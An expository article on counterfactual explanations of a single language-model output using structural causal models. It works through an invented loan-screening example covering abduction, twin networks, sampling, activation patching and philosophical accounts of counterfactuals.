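# Counterfactual explanation of a single model output with structural causal models

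## What does it mean to ask why a model gave one particular output?

A counterfactual explanation of a single model output is a claim that this particular output would have been different without some feature of the input or of the model's workings. Structural causal models, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed from the mid-1990s onwards, give such claims an exact meaning. They describe a system as variables, each with a function that determines its value, so one can change a single variable and work out the effects.

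The example throughout, with invented numbers, is a bank that screens loan applications with a language model. One application says "part-time" in the line on employment, and the model answers "deny". Over many runs on exactly this text, the model denies with probability 0.7. With "full-time" in that line and every other word the same, it denies with probability 0.4.

"Why did the model deny this application?" can mean several things. An auditor with access to past decisions might look for what is associated with denials by counting how often applications that mention part-time work were denied. Another auditor, with access to the model itself, could change "part-time" to "full-time", run the model many times on each version, and find that "part-time" raises the denial rate by 0.3. The applicant wants to know whether her own denial would have been an approval if the form had said "full-time".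 The auditors' results don't determine this, because the model also denies the full-time version four times in ten, and her run might have been one of those.

In machine learning, "counterfactual explanation" often means a nearby input for which the model gives a different output, such as the same application with a slightly higher income. Such an input shows one way to get a different output, but it doesn't establish whether the changed feature caused the output the applicant actually received.

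### Three levels of question

The auditors' questions and the applicant's belong to different levels of what Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, call the Pearl Causal Hierarchy. They match the levels to seeing, doing and imagining. With X for the word on the form and Y for the answer, the levels look like this:

- Association: P(Y = deny | X = part-time), the share of denials among applications that happened to contain the word.
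- Intervention: P(Y = deny | do(X = part-time)), the share of denials when somebody sets the word, whatever it would otherwise have been.
- Counterfactual: P(Y_full-time = approve | X = part-time, Y = deny), the probability that the answer would have been "approve" with "full-time", given that the form in fact said "part-time" and the model in fact denied it.

Evidence from one level is not enough by itself to answer questions at the next. For example, an association may not show what an intervention would do. If part-time applicants tend to state lower incomes and the model responds only to income, denials will be associated with "part-time" in the archive even though the word has no effect on the model's decisions. An association can even have the opposite sign from the causal effect. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a population in which 74% of the patients who took a drug survived,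 against 32% of those who did not. Yet if a health official gave the drug to everybody, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody took it. The drug is associated with survival in the records because physicians prescribe it mostly to patients with a certain symptom, and in this population only people with a natural resistance to the disease have that symptom.

This trap is fairly easy to avoid with a language model, because whoever controls the text can change one word and keep the rest. Going from the average to the single case is harder, and the reason is easier to see once we know where chance enters as the model produces an answer.

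### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and symbols. It turns the text into numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write this as a_l = f_l(a_{l−1}), where a_0 is the input and a_l stands for the activations at layer l, that is, the numbers computed there for this input. At the end the network assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary, and a formula known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

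p(v) = exp(s_v / τ) / Σ_w exp(s_w / τ)

Here s_v is the score of token v, the sum runs over all tokens w, and τ is the temperature, a setting the operator chooses. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) describe how a sampler then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the text. The longer text goes back into the network, and the process repeats until the sampler draws a special token that marks the end. Many systems also discard the least probable tokens before the draw.

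A high temperature makes the probabilities more even, and a low one concentrates them on the most probable token. Suppose the model's whole answer is one token, "approve" or "deny", and 0.7 and 0.4 are the denial rates at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 they become about 0.84 and 0.31. The formula is undefined at τ = 0, but by convention the software then always takes the most probable token. The part-time text would get "deny" every time and the full-time text "approve" every time. So the size of the average effect depends on a setting outside the network. At any temperature above 0, the network produces only the probabilities, and a random draw decides which answer the applicant sees.

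### The structural causal model and the unit

Bareinboim and colleagues define a structural causal model by four components: exogenous variables U, endogenous variables V, a set of functions, and a probability distribution P(U) over the exogenous variables. The exogenous variables are background factors that the model does not explain. Each endogenous variable V_i is explained by a function f_i, which computes its value from some of the other endogenous variables (its "parents") and some of the exogenous ones: v_i ← f_i(pa_i, u_i). If no variable depends on itself through a chain of others, one setting of U fixes the value of every other variable in the model.

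A very small model of the loan screener needs two functions. One determines the word X from whatever led the applicant to write it, and the other determines the answer Y from X and a number R, which the sampler draws uniformly between 0 and 1. The answer is "deny" if R is below 0.7 when X is "part-time", or below 0.4 when X is "full-time". Over many draws, this gives the rates in the example.

An intervention sets a variable to a value by replacing the function that normally determines it, and leaves the other functions unchanged. For example, do(X = full-time) replaces the function for X with the constant "full-time" and keeps the sampler's rule for turning R into an answer. Drawing new values for the exogenous variables under this intervention produces the interventional distribution, which here is 0.4 for "deny" and 0.6 for "approve".

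A unit is one setting u of all the exogenous variables, and Y_x(u) is the value Y takes in that unit when an intervention sets X to x. Suppose the applicant's draw was 0.55. Then Y_part-time(u) is "deny" and Y_full-time(u) is "approve", so the word determined the output in her case. With a draw of 0.2, the output would have been "deny" with either word. A unit-level counterfactual states what Y would have been in a unit if X had taken a value it did not take there. When u is unknown, we have to infer what we can about it from what happened. This step is called abduction.

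The word "unit" comes from studies of populations. In their machine learning textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) note that a unit is commonly an individual person, though the choice depends on the application. For a model that samples at random, an applicant who submits the same form twice produces two units, because the model makes new random draws each time. "This very case" therefore has to include the draws as well as the text and the model.

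A claim about a unit also needs a contrast. Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, point out that "why" questions in ordinary language often omit the alternative. An explanation of why growth in the United States is 2% may be quite different depending on whether the listener expected 5% or is thinking of countries whose economies are shrinking. In the loan example, the alternative output is "approve" and the alternative employment entry on the form is "full-time". If the alternative entry had been "unemployed", the same denial might have had a different explanation, possibly one that didn't mention employment.

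### Why experiments can leave the single case open

Bareinboim and colleagues use two small models to show how experimental results can fail to settle a counterfactual. In both, one coin flip decides whether a patient gets a treatment (X = 1) or not (X = 0), and a second flip, U₂, affects whether the patient recovers (Y = 1) or dies (Y = 0). In Model A, the treatment has no effect, so Y = U₂. In Model B, the treatment reverses the effect of the second flip, so Y = U₂ for treated patients and Y = 1 − U₂ for untreated ones. Half of the patients recover in each model, with or without treatment, so a randomised trial would find no average effect in either.

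A patient who took the treatment and died must have had U₂ = 0 in both models. Without treatment, this patient's probability of survival would have been 0 in Model A, which gives Y = 0, and 1 in Model B, which gives Y = 1. No trial on these two variables, however large, could tell the models apart.

The loan screener has the same weakness. Suppose the rule for "part-time" stays the same, but the rule for "full-time" changes so that the answer is "deny" whenever R is 0.6 or more. The denial rate for "full-time" is still 0.4, but with a draw of 0.2 the original rule denies the full-time form and the altered rule approves it. An auditor could run the model a million times on each text without learning which rule the sampler follows. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) point out that, for language models in general, the exact way software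 samples from the probabilities is irrelevant to associational and interventional questions, but a counterfactual question has no definite answer until somebody specifies the sampling method.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that if one picks a structural causal model at random, from any smooth distribution over such models, the probability is zero that its interventional facts determine all its counterfactual ones. They also give an exception, a model in which Y copies X and has no exogenous factor of its own. In that model, experiments determine every counterfactual. The theorem probably matters less for software than for patients, because engineers do not pick programs at random, a program at temperature 0 comes close to the exception, and a program's functions can often be inspected. Bareinboim and colleagues say that anyone who has the mechanisms can compute the answer at any level directly.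 Still, the theorem means that one cannot derive the applicant's answer from denial rates without some further knowledge or assumption about the sampler.

A similar gap appears in interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside a model. Joshi and colleagues use the example of refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. If a classifier can predict refusals from the activations at some layer, that is associational evidence that refusal is decodable there. If researchers overwrite those activations and the refusal rate changes, they have an interventional result for the prompts they tested. The counterfactual question is what change in the activations would have made the model refuse one particular prompt when it actually complied. Joshi and colleagues complain that researchers often describe purely associational evidence in interventional or counterfactual language.

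### One unit, one observed outcome

In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, Holland (1986) writes the effect of a treatment t on a unit u, relative to a control c, as Y_t(u) − Y_c(u). Nobody can observe both values on the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect. Holland calls this general obstacle the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. If a fourth grader spends a year in a new arithmetic programme, the test at the end gives one of the two scores, but the score the child would have had after a year in the standard programme stays unknown. With a light switch, by contrast, people tend to think that flicking the switch reveals both values. Holland accepts that this belief is reasonable but insists that it rests on assumptions. If the light had been going on and off for no apparent reason, a single flick would show much less.

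Holland describes two ways around the problem. The first, which he calls the scientific solution, is to assume that something stays constant. A scientist who knows a piece of lab equipment well may assume that its response to c an hour ago is also its response to c now, then apply t and compare. This works only if the response does not depend on when it is measured and the earlier exposure had no lasting effect. Holland considers such assumptions strictly untestable, though careful work can make them convincing. The second, the statistical solution, estimates an average effect instead of the effect on a single unit. Researchers expose some units to t and others to c, and estimate the average effect as the difference between the two means, E(Y_t) − E(Y_c).

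The figure of 0.3 in the loan example is an average effect of this sort, taken over the sampler's draws. It would be enough for a regulator who wants to know whether the word "part-time" reduces people's chances of getting a loan, but it does not answer the applicant's question about her own case. Typing "full-time" into her form and running the model again would not answer it either, because the sampler would make a new draw and the new answer would belong to another unit. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the products of such interventions as "unrelated new observations". Answering her question would require changing the word while keeping the same draw. At temperature 0 there is no draw, and a system that had recorded its random numbers could reuse them, which would make it more like Holland's light switch than his fourth grader. A service that samples afresh each time and keeps no record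 of its draws is like the fourth grader.

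## How does a structural causal model say what would have happened in one case?

If the applicant's draw wasn't recorded, it can't be reused, but her denial is still evidence about what it was. The sampler in the loan example denies a part-time form only when the draw is below 0.7, so her draw can't have been 0.9. A structural causal model makes this reasoning exact, and here it gives the probability that she would have been approved if her form had said "full-time".

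### Abduction, action and prediction

The calculation has three steps. Plecko and Bareinboim (2023), in *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations*, set them out for a structural causal model, some evidence e about the case, and the supposition that X had been x:

- Abduction: update P(u) to P(u | e), the distribution of the exogenous variables given what happened.
- Action: replace the function for X with the constant x, and keep all the other functions.
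- Prediction: compute Y in the altered model, with the exogenous variables distributed according to P(u | e).

As a formula, this is

P(Y_x = y | e) = Σ_u 1[Y_x(u) = y] · P(u | e)

where the bracket counts as 1 for a unit in which Y would have been y, and as 0 for any other unit. If an exogenous variable is continuous, an integral replaces the sum.

The two exogenous variables in the loan example are R, the sampler's draw, and H, whatever in the applicant's history led her to write "part-time". We assume R and H are independent, which is reasonable because the random number generator has no access to the applicant's history. The evidence is X = part-time and Y = deny.

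Before the decision, R is uniform between 0 and 1. The denial rules out draws of 0.7 or above, so abduction leaves R uniform between 0 and 0.7. It also changes what we believe about H, but this makes no difference, because the action step removes the only function that uses H. With the word now fixed at "full-time", the sampler denies the form only if R is below 0.4. The form would therefore have been successful if R was somewhere between 0.4 and 0.7:

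P(Y_full-time = approve | X = part-time, Y = deny) = (0.7 − 0.4) / 0.7 ≈ 0.43

So the applicant would more likely than not have been denied anyway, even though the interventional distribution gives an approval rate of 0.60 for full-time forms. The table shows where the two numbers come from.

| Draw R | Answer to "part-time" | Answer to "full-time" | Probability before the decision | Probability after the denial |
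|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.4 | deny | deny | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | deny | approve | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 0.7 or above | approve | approve | 0.30 | 0 |

Half of the 0.60 comes from draws of 0.7 or above, which lead to approval whether the form lists part-time or full-time work. An applicant who was denied did not have one of those draws. If the model had approved her part-time form, her draw would have been 0.7 or above, and the model would certainly have approved "full-time" as well. Averaging over the two possible decisions on the part-time form gives the interventional probability again: 0.7 × 0.43 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.60.

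Both numbers are correct. The 0.60 is her chance of approval if she submits a changed form tomorrow, and the 0.43 is the chance that she would already have been approved if she had submitted the changed form the first time.

Plecko and Bareinboim also point out that without an action, the procedure answers associational questions, such as how often the model approves forms marked "part-time" (0.30 here). Without abduction, it answers interventional questions, and gives 0.60. A counterfactual question such as the applicant's needs both steps.

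How much abduction can establish depends on the evidence. In a lecture on counterfactuals in *Causal Inference with Graphical Models*, Peña asks what a student named Joe would have scored on a test if he had studied for twice as long. The model has three measured variables with one background factor each, and Joe's measurements determine all three factors, so the answer is a single score. In the loan example, the denial only narrows the draw to a range, so the answer is a probability. If the bank had logged the draw, the answer would be a single outcome.

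### Composition and effectiveness

The potential outcomes Y_x(u) in a structural causal model obey a few general rules. Two of them are useful for checking whether a method really computes counterfactuals. In the form Peña gives, with Z standing for any other variable, they are:

- Effectiveness: X_xz(u) = x. If an intervention forces X to be x, then X is x, whatever else the intervention sets.
- Composition: if Z_x(u) = z, then Y_xz(u) = Y_x(u). Forcing Z to take a value it would have had anyway changes nothing else.

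For example, let Z be the denial probability that the network computes from the form. With "full-time" on the form, Z is 0.4. If an engineer changes the word to "full-time" and also overwrites Z with 0.4, the answer must be the same as if she had only changed the word.

In a special case of composition, usually called consistency, setting a variable to the value it actually had leaves the outcome unchanged: if X(u) = x, then Y_x(u) = Y(u). The applicant's form said "part-time" and the model denied the application, so the probability that the model would have denied it with "part-time" is 1. A published procedure discussed later gets a case like this wrong.

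Peña lists a third rule, reversibility, which excludes multiple solutions in models where variables affect each other in a loop. In a model without loops, reversibility follows from composition.

### Two worlds in one graph

In 1994, Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl proposed a way to get the same answers without a separate abduction step. They put the actual and the counterfactual world into one graph, the twin network, and treat the counterfactual question as an ordinary question about conditional probability. Balke and Pearl (1997), in *Probabilistic Counterfactuals*, describe the procedure in four steps, which look like this for the loan screener:

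1. Draw the actual world, with arrows from H to X, from X to Y, and from R to Y. Then add copies of the endogenous variables, X* and Y*, with an arrow from X* to Y*. Don't copy H and R. Instead, draw a second arrow from each of them to the corresponding copy, and give X* and Y* the same functions as X and Y.
2. Enter what happened in the actual world: X = part-time and Y = deny.
3. In the counterfactual world, delete the arrow from H to X* and set X* to "full-time".
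4. Compute the probability that Y* is "approve", using any standard method for probabilistic networks.

After the third step the graph is a single line:

H → X → Y ← R → Y* ← X*

The two worlds are connected through R. The denial at Y changes the probabilities for R, and these change the probabilities for Y*.

For the fourth step, it's enough to know which of the three ranges in the table R falls into. We multiply the probability of each range by the probability of "deny" at Y and of "approve" at Y*, both of which are 0 or 1 because the functions are deterministic:

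P(Y = deny, Y* = approve) = 0.4 × 1 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 × 1 = 0.3

The probability of a denial at Y is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. Dividing 0.3 by 0.7 gives 0.43, as before.

Balke and Pearl use the same method in general. A variable's background factors, however complicated, matter only through which function from causes to outcome they select. With two possible words and two possible answers, there are four such functions: always deny, always approve, deny only "part-time", and deny only "full-time". The threshold rule gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0. A variable with n values and m combinations of causes has n^m functions, so a single token from a vocabulary of 50,000, compared across two prompts, has 2.5 billion. Somebody with the sampling code doesn't need to list them, because the code is itself the function.

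### What the twin network gains

The twin network saves no work in the loan example, but it becomes useful when several exogenous variables affect the same outcome. These variables may be independent at first, but observing the outcome usually makes them dependent, and the abduction step then has to store their whole joint distribution, P(u | e). The twin network avoids computing this distribution explicitly, which Peña gives as its main advantage.

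To see why the dependence matters, suppose the bank's software also picks one of two sets of instructions for the model, each with probability one half. With the strict instructions, the model denies part-time forms when R is below 0.8 and full-time forms when R is below 0.5. With the lenient instructions, the cut-offs are 0.6 and 0.3. The overall denial rates are still 0.7 and 0.4. But after a denial, R can be 0.75 only if the software picked the strict instructions.

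The correct answer to the applicant's question is still 0.43. If an auditor updated the instructions and the draw separately, then combined them as if they were independent, she would get 20/49, or about 0.41. The error is small here, but it can be much larger. If an outcome depends only on whether two coin flips match, we learn nothing about either coin on its own from the outcome, so an auditor who updates them separately loses all the information. A twin network preserves these dependencies in its graph. Balke and Pearl note that the computation can still grow exponentially with the number of causes a variable has.

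Some of this work is avoidable because many variables have the same value in both worlds. Suppose the form also has a line for income, I, and the model reads it as well. Changing the employment line doesn't affect the income line, so I and I* are equal in every unit and one node can stand for both. More generally, Balke and Pearl prove that the calculation requires the function of a variable only if

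- the variable is downstream of whatever the counterfactual changes,
- there is evidence about it or about something further downstream, and
- its known causes do not completely determine it.

Conditional probabilities are enough for the other variables. In the loan example, only Y meets all these conditions. An auditor who wants to respond to the applicant therefore needs to know how the sampler turns a draw into an answer, but not how applicants come to write "part-time".

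Duplicate variables also make it harder to read independence from the graph. Under the usual rule, d-separation, two variables are independent given a third if the third blocks every path between them. Shpitser and Pearl, in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, warn that this rule can mislead in a twin network because it ignores the fact that two nodes may always be equal. Suppose the applicant's salary determines the income line, apart from occasional typing errors, and affects the model's answer in no other way. Once we know I, the salary tells us nothing more about Y*, because I* is the same as I. But d-separation treats the path from the salary through I* to Y* as open, because it doesn't go through I. Any independence the rule finds is genuine, but it misses some that come from the deterministic links.

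Shpitser and Pearl solve this by merging duplicates before they apply the rule. They start with the variables that have no causes in the graph and work downwards. Two copies are the same variable if they share their function and exogenous factors, and each pair of corresponding causes is either shared or has the same value. They call the result a counterfactual graph. It can include more than two worlds, for example if the applicant asks about "unemployed" as well as "full-time". If a question requires two merged nodes to have different values, its answer is 0, as with the probability that the model would have approved the denied form with "part-time" on it.

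### Why probabilities are not enough without functions

All the calculations so far used the sampler's rule. A causal Bayesian network contains less information. It has the same arrows as a structural causal model, but instead of a function, each variable has a table of its probabilities given its causes. The table for Y would contain the denial rates 0.7 and 0.4, and R would not appear.

In 2023, Sander Beckers showed that the three steps don't work for these networks, contrary to what Pearl wrote in his book *Causality*. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (Galhotra and Halpern, 2024) reports his finding and gives a small counterexample. An exogenous variable U is always 1, Y copies U, and when Y is 1, X is either 0 or 1 with equal probability. We observe that X is 1, and then ask for the probability that X is 1, without supposing any change. The answer must be 1.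 But abduction leaves U unchanged, because its value was already certain, and there is no action to perform. The prediction step then takes the probability of X from the table and returns 1/2.

The same thing happens with the loan screener. The draw isn't a variable in the network, so abduction has nothing to update. In effect, the procedure makes a new draw and so describes another unit. For the form that the model just denied, it gives a probability of 0.7 that the model would have denied it with "part-time", which violates consistency. For "full-time", it gives a 0.60 probability of approval instead of 0.43.

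Adding a background variable to the network isn't enough to fix this, because the table doesn't determine how that variable works. Balke and Pearl illustrate this with a firing squad. The captain signals either to shoot or to release the prisoner, and a rifleman named Bob follows either signal 90% of the time. On one occasion, the captain signalled to release the prisoner and Bob didn't fire. Would Bob have fired if the captain had signalled to shoot?

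If Bob sometimes fails to shoot because his gun jams, the probability that he would have fired at the release signal is 8/9. He follows either signal with probability 0.8, can't fire with probability 0.1, and fires regardless with probability 0.1. He didn't fire, which rules out the last possibility and leaves 0.8 out of 0.9. If he fails only because he sometimes reverses the two signals, the probability is 1, because his not firing shows that he hadn't reversed them this time. Both versions have the same table of probabilities. When only such tables are available, Balke and Pearl (1994), in *Counterfactual Probabilities*, can in general derive only upper and lower bounds.

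Galhotra and Halpern get a single answer from the tables by adding the assumption that the outcomes a variable would have under different settings of its causes are independent. For the loan screener, the denial of the part-time form would then be no evidence about what would have happened to the full-time form, and the answer would be 0.60. Galhotra and Halpern acknowledge that the assumption is inappropriate if a hidden factor affects the outcome under several settings, and R is such a factor in the threshold model.

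Another assumption gives 0.43. Suppose there is no unit in which the model would approve "part-time" but deny "full-time". This is a case of what the literature calls monotonicity. If it holds, and nothing influences both the word on the form and the draw, Peña's formula for the probability that a cause was necessary gives

(P(deny | part-time) − P(deny | full-time)) / P(deny | part-time) = (0.7 − 0.4) / 0.7 ≈ 0.43

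The answer for the applicant therefore doesn't depend on every detail of the threshold rule. Any monotone sampler with these denial rates gives the same number, but a non-monotone one can give a different number.

### Learning the functions from data

When the functions are unknown, one option is to train a model to approximate them. *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks* (Vlontzos, Kainz and Lee, 2022) uses neural networks for this. The trained "deep twin networks" estimate counterfactuals as a twin network does, without a separate abduction step.

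Vlontzos and colleagues use an epidemiological example with a risk factor and a disease to show that training can't overcome the problem with the firing squad. The table shows two possible populations, divided by how people respond to exposure.

| How people respond | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Ill only if exposed | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Never ill | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Always ill | 1/6 | 1/3 |
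| Ill only if not exposed | 1/6 | 0 |

In both populations, two thirds of people become ill if exposed and one third if not. For someone who was not exposed and became ill, the probability that exposure would have kept them healthy is 1/2 in the first population and 0 in the second. Epidemiologists usually assume that a risk factor never protects anyone, so they would reject the first model even though it fits the data perfectly.

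Vlontzos and colleagues therefore restrict what the network can learn. They assume that treatments and outcomes can be ranked, and that if a higher treatment makes higher outcomes more likely in general, it doesn't make them less likely in any particular case. They call this counterfactual ordering and prove that it amounts to requiring monotone functions. They report that the restricted network gives accurate estimates on real and semi-synthetic data from medicine, epidemiology and finance.

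These results depend on the restriction, which the training data can't confirm. Vlontzos and colleagues say the analyst has to judge whether it is reasonable in a given domain. It may well be reasonable for a loan decision, where "approve" is clearly better than "deny" for the applicant. It is harder to see how the restriction would apply to text in general, since the tokens in a vocabulary have no natural ranking. If the bank has its own sampling code, it has no reason to learn an approximation of that code.

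### Closest worlds and interventions

Philosophers had theories of counterfactuals before structural causal models existed. The best known is David Lewis's, in which "if A had been the case, C would have been the case" is true if, among the possible worlds where A holds, C holds in those most similar to ours. Lewis takes the ordering of worlds by similarity as given.

Balke and Pearl object that the theory doesn't specify the ordering precisely enough to compute anything. They also show that an obvious candidate, which the computer scientist Matthew Ginsberg suggested in 1986, fails. On his measure, the closest world is one where we have to give up the fewest of our statements about the actual world. Suppose 26 dominoes, A to Z, stood in a row and all fell after somebody tipped the first. Most people would say that if B had not fallen, Z would not have fallen either. But by Ginsberg's measure,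 the closest worlds are ones in which B stands and C to Z still fall, because this preserves most of the facts about which dominoes fell.

A structural causal model provides an ordering of worlds that avoids this problem. To find the closest world to a unit u in which X is x, we keep the same exogenous values u, replace the function for X with the constant x, and recompute everything downstream. If we intervene to keep domino B standing, nothing knocks over C or the dominoes after it.

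With this ordering, the loan calculation is an instance of "imaging", a method Lewis described in 1976. Imaging moves the probability of each world to the closest world in which the supposition is true. After the denial, all the probability is on worlds where the form says "part-time" and the draw is below 0.7. We move each world's probability to the world with the same draw and the word "full-time". Worlds with an approval then have a total probability of 0.43. A different ordering could give a different result. If keeping the answer "deny" counted as a similarity, the closest full-time world to a part-time world with a draw of 0.55 might be one with a draw of 0.39, and the approvals could all disappear.

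The two accounts agree on a lot. Effectiveness holds on Lewis's account because A is true in the closest world where A is true. Composition also holds, at least if there is a single closest world. If B is true in the closest world where A is true, then no world where both A and B are true can be closer.

Balke and Pearl hold that, in general, we should not reason backwards from a supposition to its causes. Suppose two prison guards have seen Bob, a member of a firing squad, shoot at a prisoner. One says that the prisoner would have died even if Bob had not fired, because the rest of the squad would still have shot. The other replies that if Bob had not fired, that would mean the captain had not given the signal, so the prisoner would be alive. Balke and Pearl side with the first guard. They keep the captain's signal as it was and change only what Bob did. They compare this with Lewis's idea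 of a small "miracle" that makes the supposition true without changing what happened before it.

Lewis's theory applies to any supposition, including "if the form had not said 'part-time'". A structural causal model can handle this one only if we specify what the form would have said instead. Balke and Pearl exclude suppositions that leave the alternative unspecified, such as "if Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots", which could mean that both were French, both Italian, or something else.

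The accounts also have different aims. Lewis wanted to explain causation in terms of counterfactuals, so he could not use causal facts to define similarity. A structural causal model starts with functions that already describe what causes what, so using it to explain what causation is would be circular. That matters little to an auditor who has access to the program and wants to know about one denial. There is also a dispute over whether such a counterfactual can be true or tested at all.

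James Woodward's interventionism, developed in *Making Things Happen* (2003), is closer to structural causal models. Roughly, Woodward holds that X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, at least under some background conditions. In his sense, an intervention must set X independently of its usual causes, affect Y only through X, and be uncorrelated with other causes of Y. If an auditor replaces "part-time" with "full-time" and her editor also deletes the income line, she has not intervened on the word alone, so a change in the answer would not show that the word was responsible. Replacing the function for X in a structural causal model meets these conditions by definition, but in an actual experiment the experimenter has to ensure them.

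Woodward also uses causal notions to explain causation, and he accepts this circularity. His theory gives a criterion for when a claim is causal, but it has no equivalent of P(u), the distribution over background factors. By his criterion, the employment line is a cause of the model's answers because changing it lowers the denial rate from 0.7 to 0.4. Calculating the 0.43 for this applicant also requires the sampler's function and the evidence that the model denied her.

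## If a deterministic network can be run again, is its counterfactual observable?

At temperature 0, the applicant's question looks much easier because there is no random draw and the answer is a fixed function of the text, Y = f(X). The model denied her form, which said "part-time". An auditor changes the word to "full-time", runs the model again and gets "approve". The auditor seems to have observed what would have happened, which Holland says nobody can do.

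In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) calls the view behind the auditor's procedure "simple semantics". On this view, you can find out what a model would have said to another prompt just by giving it that prompt. People disagree about this when the model samples at random, but according to Beckers, everyone accepts it for a deterministic model.

### Why a second run seems to be enough

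*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats a small deterministic network as a structural causal model whose only exogenous variable is the input. Fixing the input and the intervention determines every activation and the output. An auditor who has the full text of the application knows the exogenous variable, so she has nothing to infer in the abduction step. For the action step she changes the word, and for the prediction step she runs the program.

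In symbols, let x₀ be the input the model received, y₀ its actual output, and i an intervention on a word or an activation. Then

P(Y_i = y | x₀, y₀) = P(Y = y | x₀, do(i)) = 0 or 1

The first expression is the counterfactual and the second is an ordinary interventional probability for this one input. They are equal because y₀ can be computed from x₀ and the program, so observing it adds no information. With the threshold sampler at temperature 1, the denial did add information, and the counterfactual probability was 0.43 while the interventional probability was 0.60. At temperature 0 both are 1, so the applicant would have been approved.

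Programmers have long reasoned this way. In *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs* (2003), a paper on debugging, Zeller notes that a programmer can repeat a program run and vary it at will, whereas nobody can repeat history. He counts any aspect of a run as a cause of a failure if altering it makes the failure go away, whether that aspect is the input, the code, or the program's state in the middle of the run.

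### Editing an activation

A neural network's state mid-run consists of its activations. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with a value from another run, and the researcher observes the output. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) describes this as an intervention do(a = a′) on the network's computation. The argument for a second run therefore applies to activations as well as words.

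Joshi and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". What would it have output if the activations at layer 5 had been the ones it computes for "The Colosseum is in"? If the swap covers the whole layer, we can work this out without an experiment. Each layer depends only on the one before, so all the later layers would receive exactly what they receive for the Colosseum prompt, and the model would produce the same output as it does for that prompt. The same is true at layer 6 or layer 20, so we learn nothing specific to layer 5 from the result.

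Researchers learn more by replacing part of a layer. Suppose D, the score of "deny" minus the score of "approve", is the sum of contributions from two parallel components, A and B. At temperature 0, the loan model denies the loan if D is above 0.

| Run | A | B | D | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time form | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.85 | deny |
| Full-time form | −0.30 | −0.11 | −0.41 | approve |
| Part-time form, A from the full-time run | −0.30 | 0.25 | −0.05 | approve |
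| Part-time form, B from the full-time run | 0.60 | −0.11 | 0.49 | deny |
| Part-time form, A set to 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | deny |

The first two values of D give denial rates of 0.7 and 0.4 at temperature 1. The model would have approved this form if A had taken its full-time value (third row), but would still have denied it if A had been 0 (last row). Researchers often test whether a component was necessary by setting it to zero, a common form of ablation. Here the answer depends on which value replaces the original, just as the applicant's answer depends on whether the alternative to "part-time" is "full-time" or "unemployed".

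There may be no text for which A is −0.30 and B is 0.25. The third row is still correct, because the program computes an answer from those values. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) instead moves the input and propagates it through the unchanged network. This keeps the activations consistent with each other, but it changes the question, because other activations generally change along with the input.

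### What has to be true

A second run gives the counterfactual only if the auditor uses the same weights and settings. If the bank's supplier has updated the model since the denial, the new run shows how the new model responds to a full-time form. The new model might approve the part-time form too, in which case the word makes no difference to its decision. Beckers notes that different settings, such as the temperature, effectively make different models, so a run at temperature 0 doesn't settle what would have happened in a decision the bank made at temperature 1. The auditor can check for changes by running the original form again. If the answer is no longer "deny", something has changed. A repeated "deny" is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because two different models can give the same answer for one form.

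The auditor also needs the complete input, which may include instructions, the date, or retrieved documents that the bank's software added to the form. If she has the form but doesn't know whether the instructions that day were strict or lenient, the instructions are an unknown exogenous variable. She would have to infer them from the denial, and her answer could again be a probability.

The arithmetic has to come out the same each time. Beckers says only that temperature 0 makes a model deterministic "at least approximately", and rounding can differ between runs of the same program on the same input. These differences are harmless when D is 0.85, but if D is very close to 0, they might change the answer without any edit, and the auditor couldn't tell whether her edit had made the difference. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why telling a model to avoid a word can backfire, includes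 a control in which patching nothing reproduced the original probability exactly, as the consistency rule requires.

Finally, the edit must change only what its description mentions, which is harder for activations than for words. Joshi and colleagues warn that the effect of a patch may depend on where the new value comes from, how the researcher inserts it, and how strong it is. In its experiments on multiple-choice questions, *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses two kinds of altered prompt. One changes the symbol that labels the correct answer, and the other changes the answer's content. Activations from the two can carry different information even when patched into the same place, so "we patched this component" doesn't fully describe either edit.

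If this last premise is false, the second run still shows what would have happened under the edit the researcher made, but she has misdescribed that edit. If one of the other premises is false, the run may not show anything about the original case.

### Are the two runs the same unit?

Even if all four premises hold, the model processed the part-time form on one day and the full-time form on another. Imbens and Rubin, in *Causal Inference for Statistics, Social, and Biomedical Sciences* (2015), define a unit as an object or person at a particular point in time, and call it "a fundamental mistake" to treat the same physical object at different times as the same unit. If I take an aspirin for today's headache but took nothing for yesterday's, I can't just compare the two, because I may have become less sensitive to aspirin or yesterday's headache may have been worse to begin with. By their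 definition, the auditor has compared two units and observed only one potential outcome for each.

Imbens and Rubin accept that time often makes little difference to inanimate objects. For example, past experience may make us confident that water will flow when we turn on a faucet. But they insist that this is an assumption about how similar two units are, and not part of the definition of a unit.

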